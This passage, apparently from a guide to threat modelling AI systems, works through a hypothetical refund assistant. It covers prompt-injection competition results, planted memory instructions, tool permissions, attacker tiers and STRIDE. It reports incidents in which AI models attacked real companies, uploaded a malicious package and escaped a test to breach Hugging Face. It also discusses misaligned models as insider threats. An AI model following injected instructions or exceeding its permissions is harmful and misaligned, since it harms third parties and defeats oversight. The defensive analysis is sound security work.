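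The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, roughly 3%. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a fraudster sends 200 different emails, each with a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, which is a crude assumption, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the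 results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an earlier competition: one query from a selected set of attacks produced violations in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%.

These models date from 2025, and the evidence that newer ones will solve the problem is mixed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. They succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against its successor GPT-5.4 (12.6%) or the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). The three sets of figures cannot show a trend over time, because the benchmark and the competitions used different attacks and counted success differently. In all three, however, the success rates are too high for a payment system.

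Any text that the system saves and reads again is another entry point. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks through the files in which coding assistants keep notes and preferences between sessions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never disclosed credentials, but GPT-5.5 followed planted instructions to promote a brand in all ten trials, while Opus followed them in none. Ten trials per case is a very small sample, but the results show that a model that resists one kind of planted instruction may follow another, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks.

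### What tools add

If the refund assistant could only write replies, a successful injection would produce a false or embarrassing email. Once it has tools, the same injected text can make it move money using permissions it already holds.

For planning purposes, an injected instruction could make the system do anything it has permission to do, including things it never normally does. If the payment company's standard key also allows changes to the retailer's bank details, an attacker could make those changes too. Limits on single actions can also be misleading, because an attacker can repeat the action. With 2,000 orders open to refund and a limit of £50 per refund, an attacker could trigger £100,000 in refunds. A daily cap of £1,000 would reduce that exposure far more than halving the limit per refund.

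Outputs need the same scrutiny, because other software may act on them. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a model puts private information into a web address, and the information leaks when the model or the user's software opens that address. Displaying an image can be enough to open it. Sending the assistant's replies as plain text, without images or links composed by the model, largely prevents this kind of leak.

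### Making the surface smaller while it is still a plan

Planners can remove entry points and permissions altogether, and two of ETSI's provisions help them do it. Later teams are responsible for detecting attacks and training models to resist them.

Provision 5.1.3-1.2, on superfluous abilities, would apply if the model accepted images although the assistant needs only text. Attackers can hide instructions in images as easily as in text. Developers could comply by keeping image input and guarding it, but at concept stage it is simpler to leave it out, by choosing a text-only model or by removing attachments before emails reach the model. The assistant would then miss some evidence, since customers often send photographs of damaged goods. The retailer could have staff look at the photographs, which keeps the evidence and closes the entry point but uses up some of the time the assistant was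 supposed to save.

Provision 5.1.2-6 limits a system's permissions to those its function requires, and also requires the team to assess the risk of those permissions. How much it restrains the team depends on how the concept paper describes the function. An assistant described as one that "handles refunds" needs permission to pay, so the provision allows it, whereas one that "prepares refunds for approval" doesn't need that permission and can't have it. Planners have the best chance to narrow the function, because later teams will take it as given. They can also narrow the data. An assistant working on one complaint needs only that customer's orders, and the software can enforce this by giving it access to one customer's records at a time.

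The design can go further by separating untrusted text from powerful tools. Current defences do not stop every injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing on the assumption that some will succeed. Their suggestions include using several models with different permissions and letting models handle untrusted data only through narrow, well-defined interfaces. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from attacks that worked across many models.

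In the refund assistant, one model could read the email and hold no permissions. It would output only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "arrived damaged". Ordinary software would check that both were valid. A separate program, which never sees the email, would then look up the order and apply the refund rules. A fraudster could still get "arrived damaged" recorded for an intact parcel, but could do that today by lying to a member of staff. They could no longer get the assistant to refund a hundred orders or send out another customer's address. The assistant would be less flexible, because it would have to pass any complaint that doesn't fit the list to a person.

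Human approval is the other obvious safeguard, but participants in the competition succeeded by getting models to act harmfully and then describe their actions as innocent. An employee who approves refunds based on the assistant's summary could therefore be reading text that the attacker shaped. The approval screen should show the original email and the order record. The concept should mention this requirement, because reading the originals takes reviewers longer and the business case has to allow for that time.

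### A boundary that was missing

All these reductions depend on boundaries being where the diagram shows them. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that one of its own boundaries was not where it had been drawn.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs hacking exercises in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environment for the exercises in question. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected, and neither had noticed. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September:

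- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
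- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January, after it failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Later that summer, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that the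 incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

The boundary consisted only of a sentence in a prompt and a belief that two companies shared. A sentence in a prompt may influence what a model does, but it cannot cut off network access. A data-flow diagram of the exercise would have shown no arrow to the internet, and reviewers rarely question a missing arrow. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and it belongs in the list of assumptions with the name of the person who will confirm it. This one is easy to check by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run. Where another company runs the environment, ETSI's provision 5.1.3-3 recommends that the operator get assurance that the company can deal with the risks it is responsible for.

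The incidents also show a gap in threat modelling that starts only from assets. Everything in the test environment was fictional, so a planner ranking systems by the value of their contents would have put it near the bottom. Anthropic now accepts that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment with no sensitive information. The exit points of such a system need as much attention as its entry points.

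Isolation would not have prevented every incident of this kind. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Their diagram would have shown that connection, and a connection check would have found it working as planned.

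## Naming the likely attackers and what they can do

The data-flow diagram shows where someone could attack the refund assistant. Planners then list the people and organisations that might do so, and describe each threat actor by motive, resources, access and tolerance of risk. Resources are money, time, skill and equipment. Access means whatever the actor can reach before the attack begins. Tolerance of risk depends on what the actor would lose if the attack were discovered, and it often explains why someone with a motive and an easy opportunity doesn't attack.

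| Actor | Motive | Resources | Access at the start | Tolerance of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Money back on goods they keep | Spare time | Can email the assistant about a real order | Low, as the order carries a name and address |
| Fraud gang abroad | Refunds in bulk | A few skilled people | Can email the assistant | High, as local police cannot easily reach it |
| Customer-service employee | Money or a grudge | Little money, but knows the refund rules | Approves refunds and reads the logs | Low, until the employee expects to lose the job anyway |
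| Rival retailer | The customer list | A company's budget | The same as any customer | Very low, as it could face a lawsuit |

Government Security Group advises teams to start with any threat assessment their organisation already has and adapt it to the new service. If they need to hire analysts, it says the analysts should research past attacks on the organisation and on similar ones. The group's examples of threat actors include investigative journalists as well as organised criminals. A retailer that thought only about theft would overlook a journalist, who might well send the assistant a hundred strange emails to see what it will promise.

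Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or vague. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic used the phrase "moderately-resourced state programs" to describe who might misuse a model. Two readers of that phrase could easily imagine budgets a hundred times apart. Zhang proposes rating each actor on six attributes, all of which describe capability rather than motive: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

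### Why capability is easier to fix than intent

Planners can estimate an attacker's capability before the system exists because that capability hardly depends on the system. A fraud gang has the same skills and tools whether or not the retailer builds an assistant. Past cases and public threat reports give some idea of those skills and tools.

Intent is harder to assess because it depends on a project that outsiders have not heard of yet. It is also hidden and can change in a day, for example when an employee loses a promotion or a campaign group calls for a boycott of the retailer. The best a planner can do is ask who would want each item in the asset register and record the answer as an assumption. For the retailer, this might be "No foreign state has an interest in our customers", which would no longer hold if the retailer won a contract to supply military bases.

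### RAND's five operational capacities

RAND (2024) published the most detailed scale of attacker capability for AI systems in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to stop the theft of frontier models. It has five categories of operational capacity (OC):

| Category | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
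| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
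| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The titles are only illustrative, so the definition applies where the two conflict. The figures are rough ceilings, which rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Five people with $50,000 therefore fall into the same category, OC3, as a gang with $1 million.

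The scale classifies operations rather than organisations. A skilled hacker group that attacks thousands of companies at random is running an OC1 or OC2 operation, even if it could manage OC3 against a target it cared about. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber-capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that such states most want to succeed. Planners choosing a category therefore have to consider both an attacker's capability and whether their system would be among a state's hundred or so serious targets that year. A state might include a defence ministry's archive but almost certainly not a refund assistant.

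The budgets can mislead because they cover only the specific operation. In an example RAND gives, a newly discovered flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost, so an asset need not be worth $500,000 to attract that kind of attack.

The evidence is also weaker for the higher categories. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. Several with national security experience said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. An organisation that judged states by the public cases would underestimate what they can do.

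RAND accepts that one scale cannot capture every mix of money, skill and access, so it suggests picking the closest category and adjusting it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this, using OC1 for a lone amateur who tricks companies by email and OC3 for a ransomware group of about ten people. For the group, it adds the average ransom sought, about $100,000, because an OC number doesn't describe motive. A planner can do the same with an entry such as "OC2, wants refunds in bulk".

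### Insiders

RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same category, OC3, as ten professional hackers with $1 million, because an organisation has to invest about as much to defend robustly against one as against the other. This grouping therefore reflects the defender's costs rather than the attacker's resources. The specific defensive measures overlap only in part.

Grouping insiders with crime syndicates at OC3 makes sense for the companies RAND had in mind, where a senior researcher may be able to reach the weights of a frontier model. It works badly for the retailer. If the planner writes "OC2" because no crime syndicate would bother with £50 refunds, employees drop out of the threat model, since OC1 and OC2 attackers start with no access. If the planner writes "OC3" to keep employees in, the designers may pay for defences against ten professional hackers. A clearer entry is "OC2, plus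 insiders", with the insiders listed by what they can access: staff who approve refunds, the administrator who holds the payment key, and the contractor who maintains the order database. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the refund limit would take little effort and would stop most of these people from raising it alone.

Outsiders can also gain inside access by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by sending an accomplice to apply for a job. The experts in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights ranked such approaches as their greatest concern and, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, considered them highly feasible for attackers at every level, including OC1. That study was about know-how, so the ranking may not hold for a payment system, though bribing a clerk still takes no hacking skill.

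### People who have no need to break in

RAND designed its scale for theft, which usually means getting past some defence. Strangers also send text to an AI system and receive answers in normal use, and some of them can do harm without breaking into anything.

The system's own users are the most obvious potential attackers. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. The spies used Anthropic's own model, so they were its users, and their victims were other organisations. An asset register that lists only what the owner could lose would miss this kind of harm.

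The refund assistant's users are less capable, but there are many more of them. If a phrase that wins an undeserved £20 refund spreads on social media and 3,000 customers try it, the retailer loses £60,000. None of them has even the skill of an OC1 hacker, and they don't form a single operation that could be placed on the scale.

Competitors can copy much of a model's behaviour through distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures. A rival AI company would score high on RAND's scale for money and staff, but distillation requires little hacking. It takes many accounts and enough computing power to train a model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*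 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI laboratories, lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect because they can be used for distillation. The retailer rents its model, so distillation is mainly its supplier's problem.

Attackers can get in through a supplier that has no hostile intentions of its own. In July 2026 an AI model broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company from which many teams download open-weight models and datasets. According to Booz Allen, the model had escaped from a test environment and found previously unknown vulnerabilities by itself. A planner who considered only Hugging Face's motives would have rated it harmless, so it is more useful to record what a supplier can read or change and who might want to attack it. The retailer's model supplier, for example, reads every complaint and can alter the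 model. A foreign intelligence service with no interest in the retailer's refunds may have strong reasons to target that supplier, so renting the model exposes the retailer to some of the supplier's attackers.

The last group is people who plant text for a system to read. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers, posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools, for instance, to give only a positive review. The text was white or too small for a person to notice. Whoever wrote it expected some reviewers to give the paper to a language model. They needed no money or hacking skill, and had no contact with the systems they hoped to influence. Planners can look for such actors by asking who writes each source in the data-flow diagram and what that person would like the system to conclude. If the refund assistant consults manufacturers' web pages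 about faults, for example, a manufacturer has a reason to add a sentence that blames the customer.

An OC number adds little for any of these actors. The entries for access and motive do most of the work.

### The AI system as an actor

Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models themselves as a danger. A model might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or an attacker might have compromised it. Such a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory, and they call this "a distinct form of insider threat". The first version of their standard, from March 2026, has no measures specific to misaligned models. They argue that defences against hostile states already cover much of the danger, and they expect later versions to address it more directly.

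There is a reasonable case for leaving threats from the model itself to safety work. Threat modelling assumes an opponent whose aims the defender cannot change, but a developer can retrain, test or withdraw a model. Whether a model is likely to act against its operators is a question about training, and security staff have few tools for answering it, so asking them to fill in a "motive" column for software invites guesswork.

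On the other hand, security staff decide what a misbehaving model could reach. The test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 did damage because the models had a working internet connection, and fixing that is ordinary security work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 AI and security leaders to rank possible projects. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that some of the researchers have a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security testing or tools for monitoring agents.

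A sensible division of work is for safety staff to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, while planners assume that it could and limit its permissions. This adds very little work at concept stage, because the limits that the retailer's planners set against prompt injection also apply to a model that misbehaves without an attacker.

### How AI moves the tiers

RAND defines its categories by how many skilled people an operation is comparable to. An amateur whose AI model does the work of ten professionals is therefore running something close to an OC3 operation, whatever the category's title suggests. More people can become able to meet the definitions even if the definitions don't change.

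On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest evidence so far that this is happening. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one did not. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review. The institute then had three OpenAI models attack it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

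| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The time and money fit easily within OC1, since five typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $840, but the work was well beyond an amateur's ability. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. AISI believes the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

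AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an amateur could not simply buy this ability. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would appear around May or June 2027.

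The lag between open-weight and closed models might shrink. In July AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. At least one open-weight model has since come close to doing so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed model from June on three new test networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest test network.

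Open-weight models can already do some work that used to need a specialist. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and the model used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000, the whole of an OC1 budget.

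Planners also have to allow for improvements in AI cyber ability before launch. AISI measures this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of work for a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and later models exceeded the trend. At that rate, task length would grow about eightfold during a project that takes fourteen months from concept to launch.

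AI supplies skill and labour cheaply, but it can't give an amateur an employee's login, legal cover from a government or people who can enter a building. It therefore mainly narrows the gap between OC1, OC2 and the hacking gangs in OC3. OC4 and OC5 operations still have resources that running a model can't provide.

### What the tests leave open about real targets

Nobody was defending Zero Energy, whereas a real company's security team would have 15 hours to notice a 15-hour attack, and a model that has to avoid setting off alarms may need longer or fail. A setup error also gave the model a head start. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. Epoch's estimate compares models' scores with one another and involves no targets, so a six-month difference in scores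 could mean many more successful break-ins or hardly any.

A security team might not have stopped the model either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two organisations that run essential services. Its teams took over central parts of both networks, and only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often security teams fail to stop such attacks.

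Evidence from real attacks is growing but hard to interpret. Booz Allen cites reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026, though the firm sells cyber defence and so has an interest in raising the alarm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that AI's cyber risks began to materialise with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. But disclosures are not attacks, and some come from defenders who use AI to search their own software.

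*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. A project at concept stage can date its first assessment and name the event that will trigger a review. For the fraud gang, the retailer's planner might write: "As of December 2026, the gang is at OC2 for money and people. We assume it will have OC3 technical skill by launch. We will review this rating when an open-weight model completes Zero Energy."

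## Turning assets, entry points and actors into a rated list of threats

The planner of the refund assistant now has four assets in the register, eight flows in the diagram and four actors. Combining every asset with every flow and every actor gives 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 combinations, most of which make no sense. For example, a rival retailer cannot write to the logs. The planner has to find the combinations that could happen, describe them clearly enough for others to check, and decide which matter most.

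### Writing a threat as one sentence

"Prompt injection" is the name of a technique. It leaves open who would use it against the retailer and what the retailer would lose. A complete threat statement has an actor, an entry point, an action, an asset and a harm:

*A fraud gang (actor) emails the inbox (entry point) with hidden instructions that trigger refunds (action) through the assistant's authority to pay (asset), and the retailer loses money on orders nobody complained about (harm).*

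Different people can check different parts of this sentence. Fraud staff know whether gangs target the retailer, an engineer can confirm that strangers' emails reach the model, and the finance team can estimate the loss. If the planner can't fill in the entry point, either the threat is impossible or the diagram is missing an arrow.

Writing down a threat is wasted work if the entry is too vague to assess. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, one team listed 27 threats, but the researchers could not judge 15 of them because they contained too little information, which left 12 usable threats. For instance, the team had agreed that an attacker could hack a phone without discussing how. A second team, using a method designed to keep the list short, recorded only 13 threats but in more detail, and the researchers judged all 13 correct.

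### Finding threats from a rough sketch

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is the best-known way of searching a diagram for threats. The name is made from the initials of six categories:

| Category | What the attacker does | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A fraudster writes in a real customer's name |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | An employee raises the refund limit |
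| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | An employee approves a false refund and blames the assistant |
| Information disclosure | Obtains information without permission | A customer receives another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from working | Junk email fills the inbox |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | A stranger's email controls the assistant's payments |

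In STRIDE-per-element, the team asks which categories apply to each part of the diagram. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the team asks this about each flow together with the parts it connects. For the refund assistant, six categories and eight flows make 48 questions, which a small group could answer in an afternoon.

The STRIDE categories describe what an attack achieves, so planners still have to know which attacks are possible. Many attacks also fit several categories. Prompt injection, for example, is elevation of privilege if it triggers a payment and information disclosure if it leaks an address. Once the group has written a threat down, its category isn't worth arguing about.

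An attack tree works backwards from something the attacker wants. The goal goes at the top, and the branches below it are ways to reach it. For "obtain refunds that nobody is owed", the first branches might be:

- make the assistant pay, by hiding instructions in an email *or* by planting a false line in the returns policy;
- use the payment key directly, by copying it *and* connecting from a computer that the payment company accepts;
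- get an employee to approve the refund, by bribery *or* with a misleading summary.

A defender must block every alternative joined by "or", but only one of the steps joined by "and". For example, if the payment company accepts orders only from the retailer's own servers, a thief who has copied the key still can't use it from elsewhere. Planners can draw the top two levels of a tree at concept stage, but the lower branches depend on design details. Each tree covers only one goal, so it makes sense to draw trees only for the one or two worst harms.

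Catalogues list attacks that others have already seen or thought of. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, which records how real attackers behave, and ATLAS, which does the same for attacks on AI. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a top-ten list for applications built on language models and a longer guide, the AI Exchange. As Wäspi (2025) explains in the master's thesis *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, the AI Exchange groups threats by whether they arise through normal use of a model, during its development or from attacks on the running application. A retailer that rents its model can leave most of the development threats to its supplier. Like NIST's taxonomy, the AI Exchange is a poor checklist for ordinary break-ins, because it covers conventional attacks on software in a single entry.

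*ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025), a study of security in financial technology, recommends combining STRIDE with ATT&CK. It argues that STRIDE concentrates on a system's internal parts and offers no countermeasures, while ATT&CK gives little guidance on internal weaknesses. Its method links each part of the diagram to a known attack technique and then to a defence. Some techniques fit several STRIDE categories, and for these the method relies on the closest match and the analyst's judgement.

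*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) raises a more basic objection to catalogues. To check one attack from ATLAS, a team must work out how each step would happen in its own system, which it can do only if it can see the whole system, and it must then start again for the next attack. The paper proposes starting from eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters, and asking which of nine degrees and kinds of control an attacker could gain over each. For example, an attacker may be able to read a whole asset, or only observe how often the system uses it.

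Control over one asset can lead to control over another. In the refund assistant, a stranger who can only add text to the model's input can still influence its output, including requests for payment. By following this chain, the planner finds the most expensive threat without knowing the name of any attack. The full method begins with a list of known vulnerabilities, which doesn't exist at concept stage. But teams using the method also write down and justify their assumptions about bought-in components, even those they cannot inspect, and a planner with a rented model can do that immediately.

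Starting from assets also shortens the list. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose customer data as its key asset and confidentiality as its goal. The paper's tool, ThreatFinderAI, then suggested six threats to the data. Three applied only to model development, and the firm already faced another because it kept customer records in the cloud. The remaining two were that sensitive data could leak through the prompts or appear in the letters. However, the shorter list can miss important threats if the initial priorities are wrong. The firm gave accuracy a low priority because an adviser would check every letter. If advisers began to approve letters without reading them, the list would not include the resulting threats.

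For a one-page concept, a reasonable order is to go through the flows with STRIDE, compare the result with one AI catalogue, and draw an attack tree for the worst harm.

### The UK government's example

The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, updated in March 2026, shows what a finished list can look like. It concerns a fictional Department of Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Technologies, and lists 14 threats, each with a STRIDE category:

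| Category | Number of threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 2 | Someone logs in with a reused password |
| Tampering | 2 | A malicious user redirects a grant to another bank account |
| Repudiation | 2 | An official denies having authorised a grant |
| Information disclosure | 3 | Staff at the cloud provider copy data |
| Denial of service | 3 | Hardware fails |
| Elevation of privilege | 2 | A public user gains an administrator's powers |

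Despite the department's name, the system is an ordinary online service through which small firms apply for grants. None of the 14 threats is specific to AI, so a team planning an AI system can copy the list's layout but needs other sources for the threats themselves. For example, if the department used a language model to pre-screen applications, an applicant could hide instructions to the model in the form, and the list has no entry for that.

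Most of the entries also lack something the sentence form requires. The hardware failure has no attacker. The supply chain entry doesn't name a supplier, and it gives the same vulnerability as the two password threats (weak authentication, weak passwords and stolen credentials). The redirected grant is much clearer, and it leads to a specific safeguard: users can't change their bank details online and must ask staff to check the change.

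The Government Cyber Unit estimates the effort each safeguard would take, from several days to several months. It doesn't rate the likelihood or impact of any threat, so a reader can't tell which threats are most urgent.

### How well the methods work

Researchers usually measure a team's productivity (correct threats found per hour), precision (the share of its reported threats that are correct) and recall (the share of all real threats that it finds). Recall is the hardest to measure because somebody must first list every real threat.

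In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system using either STRIDE-per-element or STRIDE-per-interaction. They found no significant difference in productivity or precision, but could not show that the variants were equivalent. The original experiment had found a difference in recall. Microsoft's documentation describes the per-interaction variant as better suited to experts, but the students who used it did slightly better, possibly by chance. Planners can probably choose whichever variant they find easier.

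Both groups found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds. The home monitoring system may simply have had fewer of them. Still, the refund assistant's most expensive threat is an elevation of privilege, so its planners should take particular care with that category.

False threats seem to be a smaller problem than slow work. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) summarises an earlier study in which students using STRIDE had high precision but low productivity. In the industrial case study, neither team reported a threat that the researchers judged false, and the teams found 3 and 2.6 correct threats an hour. Only one team used each method, so the difference in rates is weak evidence that either method is faster.

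The most relevant experiment for AI systems is von der Assen and colleagues' test of the ThreatFinderAI tool. Four experts first threat-modelled a healthcare platform that trains models on clinical data, and found 44 threats. Seven people with no stated knowledge of cybersecurity then watched a video tutorial and used the tool to analyse the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. These four included two data scientists and a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI.

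The result is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the participants chose threats from the tool's catalogue rather than finding them themselves. The catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found, so someone who accepted every relevant suggestion along with many irrelevant ones would still have counted as finding everything. The experiment also had no group working without the tool. It shows that a good catalogue can help beginners avoid omissions, but they may still need an expert to remove threats that don't apply. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the plan for a further study, notes that earlier experiments had not examined how to help people judge whether a suggested threat is real.

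Wäspi extended ThreatFinderAI to suggest threats from a data-flow diagram alone, which is about as much as planners have at concept stage. Four people from different fields each chose the four most relevant threats to two invented systems, one predicting patients' health problems and the other detecting unusual activity at a bank. The threats they chose most often became the reference list for each system. With the best settings, the tool found all four reference threats for both systems, in lists of five and seven threats. But the best settings differed between the systems, and a planner would not know in advance which to use. The reference lists were also a weak benchmark, because the four people agreed unanimously on only one of the nine threats they named for the health system and on none for the bank.

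Language models have done less well at sorting threats. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight small open models could sort six 5G mobile network threats into STRIDE categories, using 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings. Larger models generally did better but were still unreliable, and extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently help. Some outputs contained categories that don't exist in STRIDE, or explanations that contradicted the chosen category.

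The test covered only six threats, and a model that mislabels threats might still be good at finding them. The models tested were also far weaker than the best available in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the AISI test network whose design had already been through threat modelling, so a strong model can find routes that human reviewers missed or left open. However, it had a running network to probe, and nobody has shown that it would do as well with a one-page concept. For now, planners can use a strong model to suggest more threats, provided that a person checks each one against the diagram.

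### Rating likelihood and impact

The usual way to rank threats is to rate each one for likelihood and impact, then look up the combination in a table called a risk matrix. The ratings need definitions, because people may disagree about how often an "unlikely" event happens. The retailer might call a threat rare if it expects it less than once in ten years, frequent if at least once a year, and occasional in between. A loss could be minor below £10,000, severe at £100,000 or more, and serious in between.

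| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | Medium | High | High |
| **Occasional** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Medium |

A first rated list for the refund assistant might then look like this:

| Threat, in short | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud gang triggers refunds in bulk through hidden instructions | Occasional | Severe | High |
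| A customer falsely claims that goods arrived damaged | Frequent | Minor | Medium |
| An employee raises the refund limit for an accomplice | Occasional | Serious | Medium |
| A spy inside the model supplier copies the retailer's complaints | Rare | Severe | Medium |

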